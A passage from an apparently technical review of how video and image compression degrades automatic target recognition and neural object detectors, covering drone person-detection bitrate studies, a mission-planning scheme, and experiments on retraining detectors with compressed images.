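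F = |m1 - m2|² / (s1² + s2²)

where m1 and m2 are the average numbers for the two groups, and s1² and s2² are their variances. The Fisher method finds the weights that make F as large as possible.

If the targets average 20 with a standard deviation of 3, and the background averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4, then F = 100 / (9 + 16) = 4. If compression lowers the targets' average to 16 and raises their standard deviation to 4, F drops to 36 / 32, or about 1.1. The target values now overlap more with the background values, whatever threshold the recogniser uses.

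The Fisher curves' prediction was roughly right. Most of the curves from the early part of the sequences stayed level up to q15 or q20 and then sloped down, while recognition held steady up to q15 and dropped markedly from q25. An engineer who set the bitrate by the Fisher curves would have chosen a quality at most about one step too low. But the researchers compared the shapes of the curves by eye, found a few stretches misleading, and said a much larger study was needed to confirm the method.

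The predictions were worst for the late stretches because the method had many more weights than pictures. A target 40 pixels across needs 40 x 40 = 1,600 weights, but a stretch of ten frames provides only ten target pictures and 250 background patches. Under these conditions, the method can separate almost any two groups, however badly compression has damaged them. On the chart for L1608, the researchers had to scale the ratios for the last two stretches by 0.2 and 0.015 to fit them beside the others.

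The method also needs the targets' true positions, so it can't monitor a live feed. It could help an engineer choose an encoder setting before a flight, using labelled footage of similar scenes. The researchers appear to have fitted new weights at each compression level, while their filters came from uncompressed frames. If so, the ratio estimates how well a recogniser could do after training on the compressed video, and one trained on uncompressed video may fail at lower compression.

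### Trained and tested on the same ten seconds

The researchers trained the filters on the odd-numbered frames of an uncompressed sequence and tested them on the even-numbered frames of the same sequence at each compression level. Each test frame came a thirtieth of a second after a training frame. A target that grows from 5 to 40 pixels over 275 frames grows by less than 1% per frame on average. Apart from compression, each test frame was therefore almost identical to a training frame, showing the same tank at the same temperature, from the same side and on the same ground.

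The researchers did this deliberately so that any loss would come from compression and not from a shortage of training images. They never used a filter on a second sequence because the targets differed too much in angle and heat. This makes the comparison between compression levels fair, but it inflates all the detection rates. It probably also makes the 6:1 threshold optimistic, because a filter that starts with a near-perfect match can lose more peak height before it misses a target than one that faces an unfamiliar tank.

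A later experiment shows how much testing at the training distances can overstate accuracy. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a neural network on Army infrared video of four vehicle types at distances of 1 to 2.5 km. On other images from the same distances, it reached an mAP of 0.996. At 3 km, its mAP fell to 0.377 overall and 0.163 for the pickup truck, a drop that compression did not cause.

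The filters were trained only on uncompressed frames, so the study tests recognisers that have not been trained on compressed video. Sims (1997), in *Data compression issues in automatic target recognition and measuring of distortion*, had already compared the distortion from 15 compression methods and explained why a mismatch between training and test images matters. A recogniser compares a new object with stored information about how that object looks, and compression that distorts either one can prevent a correct match.

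The test also left out the packet loss that can occur on a real link. The software examined each frame separately, without a tracker that could have followed a target through a few missed frames.

### What replaced the filters

Neural networks have since replaced recognisers like Kerekes's. Correlation filters and similar techniques dominated target recognition for decades before neural networks took over, according to *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020). Designers had to choose the features that the older methods looked for, whereas a neural network learns them from labelled examples. Mahalanobis tested correlation filters on compressed images in 1999 and a neural detector on Army infrared images twenty years later, in *A comparison of target detection algorithms* (Mahalanobis and McIntosh, 2019).

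The 6:1 figure doesn't transfer to those networks, but their accuracy can also hold steady and then drop sharply as compression increases. In *Lost in Compression*, Bhowmik, Barker and colleagues (2022) trained three neural detectors on thermal images of people, bicycles and cars, then tested them on copies compressed with JPEG, a still-image format. JPEG quality settings run from 1 to 100, with lower settings compressing more. The best detector scored an mAP of 0.823 on the original images and 0.789 at quality 50, which cut the training images to about a fifth of their original file size. It scored 0.623 at quality 15 and only 0.109 at quality 5, although retraining on compressed images recovered much of that loss.

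## Detecting people from drones at falling bitrates

The tests on thermal images used single compressed pictures, whereas a datalink carries video. In a 2024 paper, Rudol and colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden measured how well neural networks find people in drone video as the bitrate falls. Two of them had published part of the results in 2019, and the 2024 paper adds a method for deciding which detector should run where.

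### The footage and the detectors

The group chose 18 clips, 69 minutes in total, from two years of flights at four places. The clips vary in weather, season, terrain, clothing and pose. The researchers encoded the downscaled 1024 x 576 clips with each of the three codecs at every test bitrate, from 20 Mbps down to 50 kbps. They took two frames a second from each version, which gave more than 8,200 pictures for each combination of codec and bitrate. They then compared the detectors' boxes with hand-marked people.

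The study tested ten detector configurations from a public collection of pretrained networks without retraining them. SSD (single shot multibox detector) predicts boxes and classes in one pass, which is fast but works poorly on small objects. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each region. R-FCN works the same way but shares more of the computation between regions.

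| Detector | Picture size the network works on | Time per frame, small onboard computer without a graphics processor | Time per frame, datacentre graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception ResNet v2 | 1024 x 576 | 21.0 s | 0.263 s |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 1024 x 576 | 3.5 s | 0.069 s |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 1024 x 576 | 3.0 s | 0.067 s |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 1024 x 576 | 2.6 s | 0.061 s |
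| SSD, ResNet-50 | 640 x 640 | 2.0 s | 0.056 s |
| SSD, Inception v2 | 300 x 300 | 0.118 s | 0.034 s |
| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 300 x 300 | 0.068 s | 0.035 s |

The other three configurations are versions of Faster R-CNN that check only 20 proposed regions per frame instead of 100 or 300. They lost very little accuracy and ran 1.25 to 1.9 times as fast on graphics processors. Twenty regions suit this footage, which has about 1.3 people per frame, but would be far too few for a crowd.

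### Accuracy against bitrate

Accuracy did not suffer for any network or codec at bitrates down to 2.5 Mbps, and the loss was small even at 1 Mbps. Below 1 Mbps, accuracy fell rapidly with H.264 and more gradually with VP9 and H.265. H.265 did best, and its accuracy held up even at 500 kbps. The researchers published accuracy as curves without a table of values, so the start of the decline is better documented than its size.

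At this picture size, 1 Mbps is 0.057 bits per pixel. Predator's old satellite link offered 0.087, so with a modern codec it would have been near the edge of the flat part of the curve. At 0.057 bits per pixel, 1920 x 1080 video would take 3.5 Mbps, though in practice it would need somewhat less because large frames usually compress better.

The gap between the codecs fits the usual estimate that H.265 needs up to 50% less data than H.264. If that holds, H.265 at 500 kbps should look about as good as H.264 at 1 Mbps, roughly where the decline begins. Block size is one reason for the gap, since H.264 must describe 2,304 blocks per frame at this resolution, while an encoder that uses 32 x 32 blocks must describe only 576.

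The encoder settings probably widened the gap. The group used FFmpeg, with the "ultrafast" preset to keep delay low. In x264, FFmpeg's usual H.264 encoder, this preset turns off the filter that smooths block edges and uses the less efficient of H.264's two methods for packing numbers into bits. H.265 always uses the more efficient kind. A drone with a good hardware encoder might therefore lose less with H.264 than these curves suggest.

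The paper also reports target bitrates, not the bitrates the encoders achieved. Xu found that an H.265 encoder can stop following its target at very low rates. If that happened here, some of H.265's lead at the lowest rates may come from using more data than the target allowed.

In a test on road video, *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found the opposite ranking, with H.265 reducing object detection far more than H.264 did. Bicycles became nearly undetectable at low H.265 quality. The paper attributes the loss to the lower quality of its H.265 video. H.265 helps a detector only if the operator uses the saved data to improve the picture, and it may offer no advantage over H.264 at twice the bitrate.

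### The confidence cut-off

The networks discarded every box with a confidence below 0.3, which probably made the accuracy curves steeper. In the earlier example, with five people, five boxes and an AP of 0.55, compression might lower the confidence of the third correct box from 0.60 to 0.28. Without a cut-off, the box drops to the bottom of the list, where precision is 3/5, and AP falls slightly to (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.52. With a cut-off of 0.3, the box disappears and AP falls to 0.40. An operator could recover some of those people by lowering the cut-off, but would also get more false alarms.

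The group also used a second score, localization recall precision (LRP), for which lower is better:

LRP = (sum of (1 - overlap) / 0.5 over the correct boxes + false alarms + misses) / (correct boxes + false alarms + misses)

With three correct boxes that each overlap the person by 0.8, one false alarm and two misses, LRP is (3 x 0.4 + 1 + 2) / 6 = 0.70. The researchers calculated LRP at the confidence threshold that minimizes it. The codecs ranked in the same order as before, and performance declined at bitrates below 2.5 Mbps.

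The best threshold can move down as confidence falls, so this score, like AP, can hide people whose detection confidence drops below an operator's fixed threshold. The group left out points where the best threshold was 0.3, because the true optimum had to be lower, and described performance there as relatively poor and unreliable.

### Small people and small inputs

Of the people in the footage, 79% were medium-sized (between 32 x 32 and 96 x 96 pixels in area), 16% were small and 5% were large, so the overall curves mainly reflect performance on medium-sized people. All the networks were much worse at finding small people, even at high bitrates. The most accurate network, Faster R-CNN with Inception ResNet v2, started to get worse at finding them somewhere between 2.5 and 1 Mbps. Large people were the easiest to find, and even the two weakest SSD networks did fairly well on them.

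There is little evidence on people who appear small in the frame. Judging from the clip totals, there are about 1,600 sightings of them, and more than 60% come from three of the 18 clips, one of which lasts 43 seconds. Because the frames are half a second apart, the same few people appear repeatedly against the same ground, so the number of independent cases is far smaller than 1,600.

The two SSD networks with a 300 x 300 input scored lower than the others throughout, but their AP hardly changed with bitrate. Much of this stability is explained by their resizing step, which shrinks the frame's width by a factor of 3.4 and its height by 1.9 before detection starts. For an 8 x 8 block, the encoder stores a coefficient for each of 64 patterns, which combine eight levels of fineness across with eight down. After an ideal resize, the smaller picture can hold only the three coarsest levels across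 and the five coarsest down, or 15 of the 64 patterns. Errors in the other 49, which include most of the fine patterns that quantisation removes first, cannot reach the network.

These networks also had less accuracy to lose, because they missed many small people at every bitrate. By contrast, Faster R-CNN and R-FCN received the 1024 x 576 frames unshrunk, so they could use the fine detail in a good stream, and their accuracy fell when that detail disappeared.

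Rudol and colleagues conclude that extra bitrate is unnecessary if only small-input networks are available. That advice is sound when detection is measured by AP, but by LRP the SSD networks' performance clearly declined below 2.5 Mbps. The paper does not report this decline separately for the small-input networks and SSD ResNet-50, so the larger network may account for it. An operator who has only a small-input detector would probably do better to cut the picture into tiles and run the detector on each one, although this multiplies the computing time and makes bitrate matter again.

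### Choosing a detector before the flight

The group used the accuracy and timing measurements in a mission-planning program. Its inputs are each detector's accuracy at each bitrate, time per frame on each machine and memory requirement, plus the capacity of each link. The program chooses which detector processes which video stream, on which machine and at which bitrate. Every frame must go to at least one detector, and the plan cannot exceed the capacity of a link or the memory of a machine.

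The program maximises the sum of

(bitrate / period) x accuracy

over the detectors it assigns, minus a penalty for each site that has to receive video. The period is the number of frame intervals a detector needs for one frame, rounded up. For example, the 20-region version of the most accurate network takes 149 milliseconds per frame in the datacentre. At 10 frames a second, that is 1.49 intervals, which rounds up to 2. One machine can therefore process every other frame, and two machines can share the stream.

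Ground processing makes sense if it saves more time than encoding, sending and decoding the video adds. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 takes 2.6 seconds on the onboard computer and 0.06 seconds in the datacentre, which leaves ample time to send the video over a slow link. Moving SSD MobileNet v2 to the datacentre saves only 33 milliseconds, and almost any radio delay would use that up.

The group demonstrated the program in a simulated flight at 15 metres over nine model people. With only the onboard computer available, an SSD network found five of the nine. With one datacentre machine, Faster R-CNN found all nine at an average confidence of 0.82. With two machines and a more accurate network, average confidence rose to 0.93.

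This demonstration shows the value of computing power but provides little evidence about bitrate. All three plans assumed a 20 Mbps link, where the accuracy curves are flat. The researchers also changed which machines were available in each case, so the program never had to choose between a weak detector on the aircraft and a strong one reached over a low-bandwidth link.

Its formula might handle that choice badly. Suppose a detector on the aircraft has an accuracy of 0.2 on 20 Mbps video, while one on the ground has an accuracy of 0.6 on 1 Mbps video. If both process every frame, the aircraft's detector scores 20 x 0.2 = 4 and the ground detector scores 1 x 0.6 = 0.6. Taken literally, the formula favours the aircraft's detector, which finds far fewer people. The researchers multiplied by bitrate to favour better video, but their accuracy figures already include the effect of bitrate.

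The curves can be used without the program to decide how to divide a link among drones. A 5 Mbps link could carry two streams at 2.5 Mbps with almost no loss of accuracy, or five at 1 Mbps with little loss. Ten streams would get 500 kbps each, and at that rate H.265 is a much safer choice than H.264. Accuracy barely improves above 2.5 Mbps, so a search team with spare capacity would do better to fly another drone than to raise the bitrate.

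On this footage, a narrow link alone was also a weak reason to move detection onto the aircraft. The networks fast enough for the small onboard computer were less accurate than the others, and good video hardly helped them. Onboard hardware has improved since then. Xu's detector and tracker, for example, took 170 milliseconds per 720p frame on a small embedded board, about six times the 28 milliseconds they took on a laptop's graphics processor, whereas the most accurate Linköping network was 80 times slower on the aircraft than in the datacentre.

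### What a live link would change

The flat part of the curves shows no loss relative to good video at 1024 x 576, but the original recordings had 3.5 times as many pixels. A person 20 pixels tall in the test video was about 37 pixels tall in the original recording, and no detector in the study received that extra detail at any bitrate. If a drone has to shrink its video to fit the link, the total loss is larger than the curves indicate.

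The earlier compression of the recordings matters less. At 60 Mbps, they had about 0.48 bits per pixel, and downscaling them averaged out many of the remaining errors. The first encoding may even have helped a little by removing sensor noise, which a live encoder has to use bits to encode.

The paper mentions a target bitrate but no cap on short bursts. An encoder that only has to meet an average can use more bits on a difficult few seconds and fewer on an easy stretch of grass. A real radio link cannot carry the burst, so the encoder has to coarsen the picture when the scene is hardest, or the video arrives late. Accuracy may therefore start to drop at a higher average bitrate in flight. The program also plans only once, before take-off, and the group left replanning during the flight to future work.

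The tests did not include packet loss either. In *Autonomous UAV Navigation for Search and Rescue Missions* (2025), a drone streamed 720p video over Wi-Fi to a separate computer running the YOLOv11 detector. Lost data caused occasional glitched frames, which could make the software lose track of the person it was following.

The fixed rate of 30 frames a second and the fast encoder preset both make the results at very low bitrates worse than necessary. The group scored the detectors on only two frames a second, and a search for people who are lying still does not need 30. At 100 kbps, sending 5 frames a second would leave six times as many bits for each frame, though the gain in quality would be smaller than this suggests because each frame would differ more from the previous one.

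The detectors also had only one class to find, so the curves do not show at what bitrate a detector starts to confuse a person with an animal, or a car with a lorry. In the Army's 1980 experiments, viewers needed more detail to name a vehicle than to notice it, so a test with several classes might well show losses at higher bitrates.

### Newer detectors

The networks in the study date from about 2015 to 2018. Newer detectors are more accurate and faster, but reports of their tests on drone video do not always give the bitrate. In *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, Sarmah and Ranjan (2026) ran the small detector YOLOv8-nano on a live wireless feed at 41 to 50 frames a second. It detected almost everyone from altitudes of 16 to 25 metres. The abstract gives results by altitude but no bitrate, so readers cannot tell from it whether the link limited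 the detector.

In Xu's tests, ground software using the current detector RF-DETR on H.265 drone video found 68% of events, such as people converging on one spot, at 998 kbps, 58% at 103 kbps and at most 26% at 11 to 33 kbps. The decline starts later than in the Linköping curves, but an event lasts many frames, and the software can recognise it even if the detector misses a person in some of them.

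For very small objects, the losses may begin at much higher bitrates. In *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested YOLOv8m on VisDrone, a public set of drone images with an average of 47 marked objects per image, 68% of them smaller than 32 x 32 pixels. At about 0.2 bits per pixel, compression with the still-image format AVIF cut AP for objects under 16 x 16 pixels from 0.087 to 0.046.

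In the Linköping set-up, 0.2 bits per pixel would be 3.5 Mbps, well inside the flat part of the curve. The two studies' bitrates are not directly comparable, because AVIF codes each picture separately and so needs more bits than a video codec for the same quality. Still, YOLOv8m was trained on VisDrone and worked on full-resolution tiles, so it could use fine detail that the older networks either never received or had not learned to interpret. A better detector can therefore need a higher bitrate to reach its full advantage.

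Curves from four Swedish locations may not apply elsewhere either. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained the small detector YOLO11n on images from mountain searches and set its confidence threshold at one location. At new locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended.

They also flew a drone with a 4K camera over a trail. At 117 metres, the detector's 16 most confident boxes included a walking person in up to 92% of frames. For a person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes, the figure was between 0 and 7.5% across the detectors they tested. The recordings were close to full camera quality, so a faster link would not have helped the detectors find that person.

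## Two experiments in training on compressed images

The Linköping group used its detectors without retraining them, so some of the accuracy they lost at low bitrates may have been avoidable. A network trained on clean photographs can miss a person who is still visible in a blocky frame. Compression-aware training, in which the network learns from images compressed as they will be in use, should remove this part of the loss. Two studies from 2022 seem to disagree about how much it helps. In one, on surveillance video, it raised a detector's F1 score by about 1%. In the other, on heavily compressed thermal images, it raised the mAP of three detectors from 0.11–0.15 to about 0.6.

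### Unfamiliar images and destroyed detail

In *Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images*, Katakol, Elbarashy and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways in which compression harms a recogniser. Covariate shift means the images in use differ systematically from the training images. Semantic information loss means the picture no longer contains the detail the task needs. In their example, a car's number plate has blurred. Software that detects cars doesn't need the plate, but software that reads plates can't recover the number, however much it is trained.

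Both can happen to a single block of 8 x 8 pixels. With JPEG's standard tables, quality 5 rounds the average brightness of each block to steps of 20 levels. Suppose a block of road has a brightness of 104 and a block of car 110. Each is rounded to 108, so the car vanishes. If the two blocks are 12 levels brighter, at 116 and 122, they are rounded to 108 and 128. The car survives, but its contrast with the road has more than tripled and its edge follows the block boundary. A model trained on clean images may not recognise it, but one trained on images compressed this way can learn to.

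Three scores are enough to estimate how much of a loss is recoverable:

- A is the score of a clean-trained model on clean images.
- B is the score of the same model on compressed images.
- C is the score of a model trained and tested on compressed images.

The total loss is then

A - B = (C - B) + (A - C)

where C - B is the part that retraining recovers and A - C is the part that remains. The share recovered is (C - B) / (A - B). The remainder is an upper limit on the destroyed detail, because a better network or more training data might recover some of it.

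Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023), in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, ran this three-way comparison on photographs. They also gave the clean-trained models the same amount of extra training on the original images, and used whichever version scored better as the baseline. Otherwise, some of the gain could have come from longer training.

### Surveillance video at five quality levels

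In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022), O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues tested YOLOv5, a fast one-pass detection network, on 50 surveillance videos from fixed, dashboard and body-worn cameras. Most of the videos had between 360 and 1080 lines. They had trained the network on 229,489 images to detect people, bikes (including motorcycles) and vehicles. They encoded each video with H.264 at five CRF settings and marked the same three classes by hand in 5,790 frames.

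| CRF | Average bitrate | PSNR | VMAF | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.32 Mbps | 44.9 dB | 96.6 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.63 Mbps | 38.2 dB | 88.2 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 0.34 Mbps | 35.1 dB | 79.4 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.19 Mbps | 32.1 dB | 67.5 | 0.84 |
| 47 | 0.12 Mbps | 29.1 dB | 53.2 | 0.76 |

The bitrate fell by a factor of almost seven between CRF 22 and CRF 37, while F1 barely changed. The slight peak in F1 at CRF 32 may be due to noise reduction, as the researchers suggest, but a difference of 0.01 could also be chance.

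These bitrates don't apply to drones. A fixed camera records the same background all day, so the encoder can copy it from frame to frame using very few bits. At 0.34 Mbps, a 1280 x 720 clip at 30 frames a second would have only 0.012 bits per pixel, about a fifth of the level at which the Linköping detectors began to lose accuracy. O'Byrne and colleagues caution that the absolute bitrates depend on scene activity and resolution.

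Detection of bikes worsened most at the highest compression. The researchers suspect that compression easily destroys a bike's thin frame, while a vehicle keeps its general shape. The detector was also more likely to miss small objects. At CRF 22, 90% of the people it missed were smaller than 112 pixels, apparently measured along the diagonal of the box after the detector had shrunk the frame to 544 x 544. At CRF 47, that figure rose to 166 pixels, so the detector was missing larger people too. The detector still found many people smaller than these sizes, so they are not minimum sizes for detection.

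Results varied little between videos up to CRF 37 but widely at CRF 47, where some scenes still gave decent results and others gave very poor ones. The worst were dark night scenes and those with uneven lighting, and fast vehicles were also hard to detect. The average F1 of 0.76 is therefore a poor predictor of performance on a night patrol.

To improve the results, the team added 22,571 degraded images to the training set. They took photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, and turned each into a short video by warping parts of it to imitate movement. They compressed the video with a randomly chosen codec and kept one frame. They also put random dates and addresses on the pictures, because the original detector often missed objects behind a timestamp.

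At CRF 47, the retrained detector's F1 was about 1% higher for each class. Compression had lowered F1 by 0.13, so retraining recovered at most about 0.01, or 8% of the loss. Some of that gain may have come from the timestamps.

### Whether VMAF predicts the fall

O'Byrne and colleagues suggest that VMAF could warn an operator that a video is too compressed for a detector. PSNR, SSIM and VMAF all fell with every increase in CRF, so all three rank the five settings in the same order. VMAF's advantage is that less of its decline came while the detector was still unaffected. Between CRF 22 and 37, VMAF went through 40% of its total decline, compared with 62% for PSNR.

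This is modest evidence for a VMAF cut-off. The researchers mention 80 in one place and 70 in another, and their averages are consistent with either, since F1 was intact at a VMAF of 79.4 and had fallen by 0.05 at 67.5. Five averages can't show where between those two values the decline begins, or whether VMAF would have singled out the night scenes that failed, which an operator would need to know. Comparing VMAF with F1 for each video would have answered the second question.

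*Data Quality Matters* (Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues, 2025) is a newer comparison that covered ten image measures but not VMAF. The researchers altered 2,126 road images with JPEG and neural compression, and also used game-engine versions of the same scenes. They correlated each measure with the change in the detector's results. A correlation of 1 or -1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Measure | Correlation with mAP | Correlation with mAP for small objects |
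|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (compares the responses of a neural network to the two images) | -0.74 | -0.55 |
| SSIM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| PSNR | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The correlation for LPIPS is negative because a higher value means a larger difference between two images. Even LPIPS accounts for only about 55% of the variation in mAP (0.74 squared), and about 30% for small objects, which matter most in drone video. The game-engine scenes may have affected the correlations, because they differ from the camera images in ways that compression does not produce.

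VMAF, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare the received picture with the original. The ground station doesn't have the original, so the aircraft would have to calculate these metrics, or an engineer could use them before a flight to choose encoder settings. PSNR is the least useful for setting a bitrate. Masykuroh et al. report, in an abstract that gives no figures, that PSNR kept rising roughly in line with bitrate while the accuracy of five detectors levelled off.

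### Thermal images at six JPEG levels

Bhowmik and colleagues used a public dataset of 640 x 512 thermal images from the camera maker FLIR, with 7,859 images for training and 1,360 for testing. Of their three detectors, Cascade R-CNN refines its boxes in several stages, FSAF finds objects in one pass, and Deformable DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. On uncompressed images, the detectors scored an mAP of 0.823, 0.815 and 0.812, respectively.

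The group then compressed all the images at six JPEG quality levels and trained a new version of each detector at each level. They tested each version on images compressed at the same level as its training images. The table uses the formula above to split the loss for Cascade R-CNN. It omits quality 95, where the loss from compression was only 0.001.

| JPEG quality | Clean-trained (B) | Retrained at that level (C) | Total loss (A - B) | Recovered (C - B) | Not recovered (A - C) | Share recovered |
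|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.789 | 0.806 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 50% |
| 15 | 0.623 | 0.749 | 0.200 | 0.126 | 0.074 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.426 | 0.718 | 0.397 | 0.292 | 0.105 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.109 | 0.613 | 0.714 | 0.504 | 0.210 | 71% |

The share recovered at quality 75 means little, because retraining at quality 95 also moved the scores up or down by about 0.003 to 0.005. At quality 5, retraining raised FSAF from 0.149 to 0.592 and Deformable DETR from 0.152 to 0.606, recovering 67% and 69% of the score they had lost to compression. Most of the drop at quality 5 therefore came from the detectors being unfamiliar with heavily compressed images. The retrained detectors still scored about a quarter below their uncompressed baselines.

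Bhowmik and colleagues describe the gains at quality 5 as 82%, 74% and 74%. Each figure is the gain divided by the retrained score (0.504 / 0.613 = 0.82 for Cascade R-CNN). Reading these percentages as the share of the loss that retraining recovered would overstate its effect.

The drop in score that remained after retraining was mostly in small objects. For objects of up to 32 x 32 pixels, retrained detectors at quality 5 scored about 35% lower than clean-trained detectors did on uncompressed images. The drop was 36% for objects of up to 20 x 20 pixels and 19% for medium-sized ones, while large objects were hardly affected. The results by size don't include clean-trained detectors on compressed images, so they don't show how much of the drop retraining recovered for small objects.

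Bicycles did worst here as well, although the sensor, codec and detectors all differed from those in the surveillance study. Bhowmik and colleagues attribute this to the thin frames and to how a bicycle seen from the front is almost a line. Bicycles also made up only 6% of the training objects, so the networks had fewer chances to learn what one looks like after compression.

### The recoverable share in other studies

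Other groups have found that training on compressed images recovers a similar share of the lost accuracy for a range of tasks and codecs. Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020), in *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*, retrained networks for object detection, human pose estimation and segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Janeiro and colleagues compressed photographs to 0.1 bits per pixel with neural codecs and with BPG, a still-image format derived from H.265. Siyavashi, Shirzad and Herglotz (2026), in *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation*, encoded three-dimensional prostate scans as video and trained a network to outline the prostate. They used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1.

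| Task and compression | Clean (A) | Clean-trained (B) | Retrained (C) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, Faster R-CNN, JPEG quality 5 | 0.703 | 0.187 | 0.559 | 72% |
| Human pose, JPEG quality 5 | 0.711 | 0.098 | 0.454 | 58% |
| Street segmentation, JPEG quality 5 | 0.454 | 0.265 | 0.374 | 58% |
| Image classification, BPG at 0.1 bits per pixel | 81% | 59.5% | 73% | 63% |
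| Scene segmentation, neural codec at 0.1 bits per pixel | 44.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 82% |
| Ultrasound segmentation, H.264 at CRF 43 | 0.869 | 0.626 | about 0.79 | about 67% |

For the three JPEG tasks, the clean score comes from images at quality 95. Poyser and colleagues say that retraining recovers performance by up to 78.4%. That figure is for pose estimation, and it is again the gain divided by the retrained score. Retraining recovered 58% of the loss on that task.

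The thermal result is therefore consistent with these studies, and the surveillance study's 8% is the outlier. Poyser's paper and the thermal study are not fully independent, since Toby Breckon of Durham University co-wrote both and they use much the same protocol. The Janeiro and ultrasound results come from other groups.

Retraining can also fail. *Operationalizing Convolutional Neural Network Architectures for Prohibited Object Detection in X-Ray Imagery*, a 2021 study that Breckon also co-wrote, applied the protocol to two sets of baggage scans. On the higher-resolution set, Cascade R-CNN still reached an mAP of 84.9 (out of 100) after retraining at JPEG quality 10. On the lower-resolution set, retraining did not reduce the loss in accuracy at quality 10, probably because compression does more damage when an image has fewer pixels to begin with, as with a distant vehicle in drone video.

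### Why the gains differ

The thermal detectors had far more to regain, having lost 81 to 87% of their mAP at quality 5, while the surveillance detector had lost only 15% of its F1 at CRF 47. This explains why they gained more points, but not why they recovered a larger share of their loss. On the thermal images, Cascade R-CNN lost only 4% of its mAP at quality 50 and 24% at quality 15, and retraining recovered 50% and 63% of those losses. Recovering a similar share would have raised the surveillance detector's F1 by 0.07 to 0.08. The comparison is rough because the metrics differ, but the actual gain of 0.01 is still much too small to be explained by mild damage.

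CRF 47 is also heavy compression. If the quantisation parameter was close to the CRF value, the step size was about 144, compared with 160 for the block average in JPEG at quality 5. H.264 limits the damage by predicting blocks from earlier frames and smoothing block edges, but Aqqa, Mantini and Shah, in *Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms* (2019), found that detectors trained on COCO performed much worse at the same setting. They recorded 30 uncompressed five-minute surveillance videos at 1080p, then encoded them with H.264 at CRF 29, 35, 41 and 47, with the bitrate capped at 2, 1.5 or 1 Mbps.

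Four detectors lost between 17 and 32% of their mAP at the mildest setting, CRF 29 with a bitrate cap of 2 Mbps. At CRF 47, YOLOv3 lost 55%, SSD about 70% and the other two about 78%, whatever the cap, presumably because the videos were already below it. Nearly all of YOLOv3's errors were missed objects. At the strongest compression, its mAP was 0.444, and removing every false alarm would have raised it only to 0.511. Between the mildest and strongest settings, AP fell from 0.74 to 0.15 for the smallest trucks and from 0.92 to 0.72 for the largest.

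These losses are probably overstated, because Aqqa and colleagues had no hand-marked objects and scored each detector against its own output on the uncompressed video. Suppose a detector marks ten objects in a clean frame, and two of them are really shadows. If it marks only the eight real objects in the compressed frame, its precision has improved from 0.8 to 1, but it is scored as missing two objects. This may explain much of the loss at CRF 29, since O'Byrne and colleagues saw almost no loss at CRF 37, but it is unlikely to explain a loss of 55 to 78%.

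The surveillance detector's training set is a better explanation for its robustness. The 229,489 images included the company's own surveillance-style footage, which a camera's encoder had probably already compressed. If so, the baseline model had already learned to handle some compression, so training on the extra images could add little, and most of the remaining loss of 0.12 would come from detail that compression had destroyed. YOLOv5 may also be unusually tolerant of compression, as it was the most robust of the five detectors that Masykuroh et al. compared.

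The extra images also made up only 9% of the combined training set, whereas every training image in the thermal study was compressed. The researchers in the thermal study trained and tested each detector at a single compression level. The surveillance detector trained on a mix of codecs at compression levels that the paper does not give, and was tested on H.264 at CRF 47. Mixing levels does not seem to be a serious handicap in itself. In the ultrasound study, 80% of the training samples were compressed, each with one of 18 random combinations of codec and CRF, and retraining still recovered about two thirds of the loss. The low share of compressed images is therefore a more likely cause than the mixture.

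Another difference is resizing. The surveillance detector shrank a 1920-pixel-wide frame by a factor of 3.5, which averages out many block edges before detection starts, as resizing did for the small-input networks in Sweden. Its input would then differ less from its original training images, so retraining would have less to correct.

The surveillance experiment changed too many things at once to show which of these causes mattered most. Retraining the same detector entirely on footage at CRF 47 would separate them. If F1 stayed near 0.77, the remaining loss would be due largely to destroyed detail. If it rose to 0.84, that would mean the 9% share was too small. Until someone runs that test, the 1% gain is evidence about adding a few degraded images to a surveillance detector's training data, and only weak evidence about compression-aware training in general.

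### What retraining costs on clean images

Aqqa and colleagues suspected that training on compressed frames would make detectors worse on high-quality ones. The thermal study and Poyser's experiments did not check this, because they tested each retrained network only at the compression level it was trained on. O'Byrne and colleagues reported the retrained detector's results only at CRF 47.

The ultrasound study did measure how much retraining hurt performance on good video. The retrained network scored about 0.83 at nearly all bitrates, while the original scored 0.864 on H.264 at about 2 Mbps. Retraining therefore lowered the score by about 0.03 on good video and raised it by about 0.16 on the worst. The original still scored higher than the retrained network at 0.35 Mbps (0.844), but lower at 0.15 Mbps (0.801).

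If a drone's link alternated between those two extremes and its detector behaved the same way, the retrained version would be better on average once the link was poor more than about a sixth of the time. A ground station could also keep both versions and choose between them frame by frame, using the quantisation setting that the decoder reads for each frame. The prostate is a large object in a predictable place, though, so the exact trade-off is likely to be different for a person 20 pixels tall.

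The retrained network was never clearly better than the original on AV1, a newer codec. But the AV1 tests stopped at 0.235 Mbps, whereas the H.264 tests went down to 0.035 Mbps, so the AV1 tests did not cover the bitrates at which retraining helped most with H.264.

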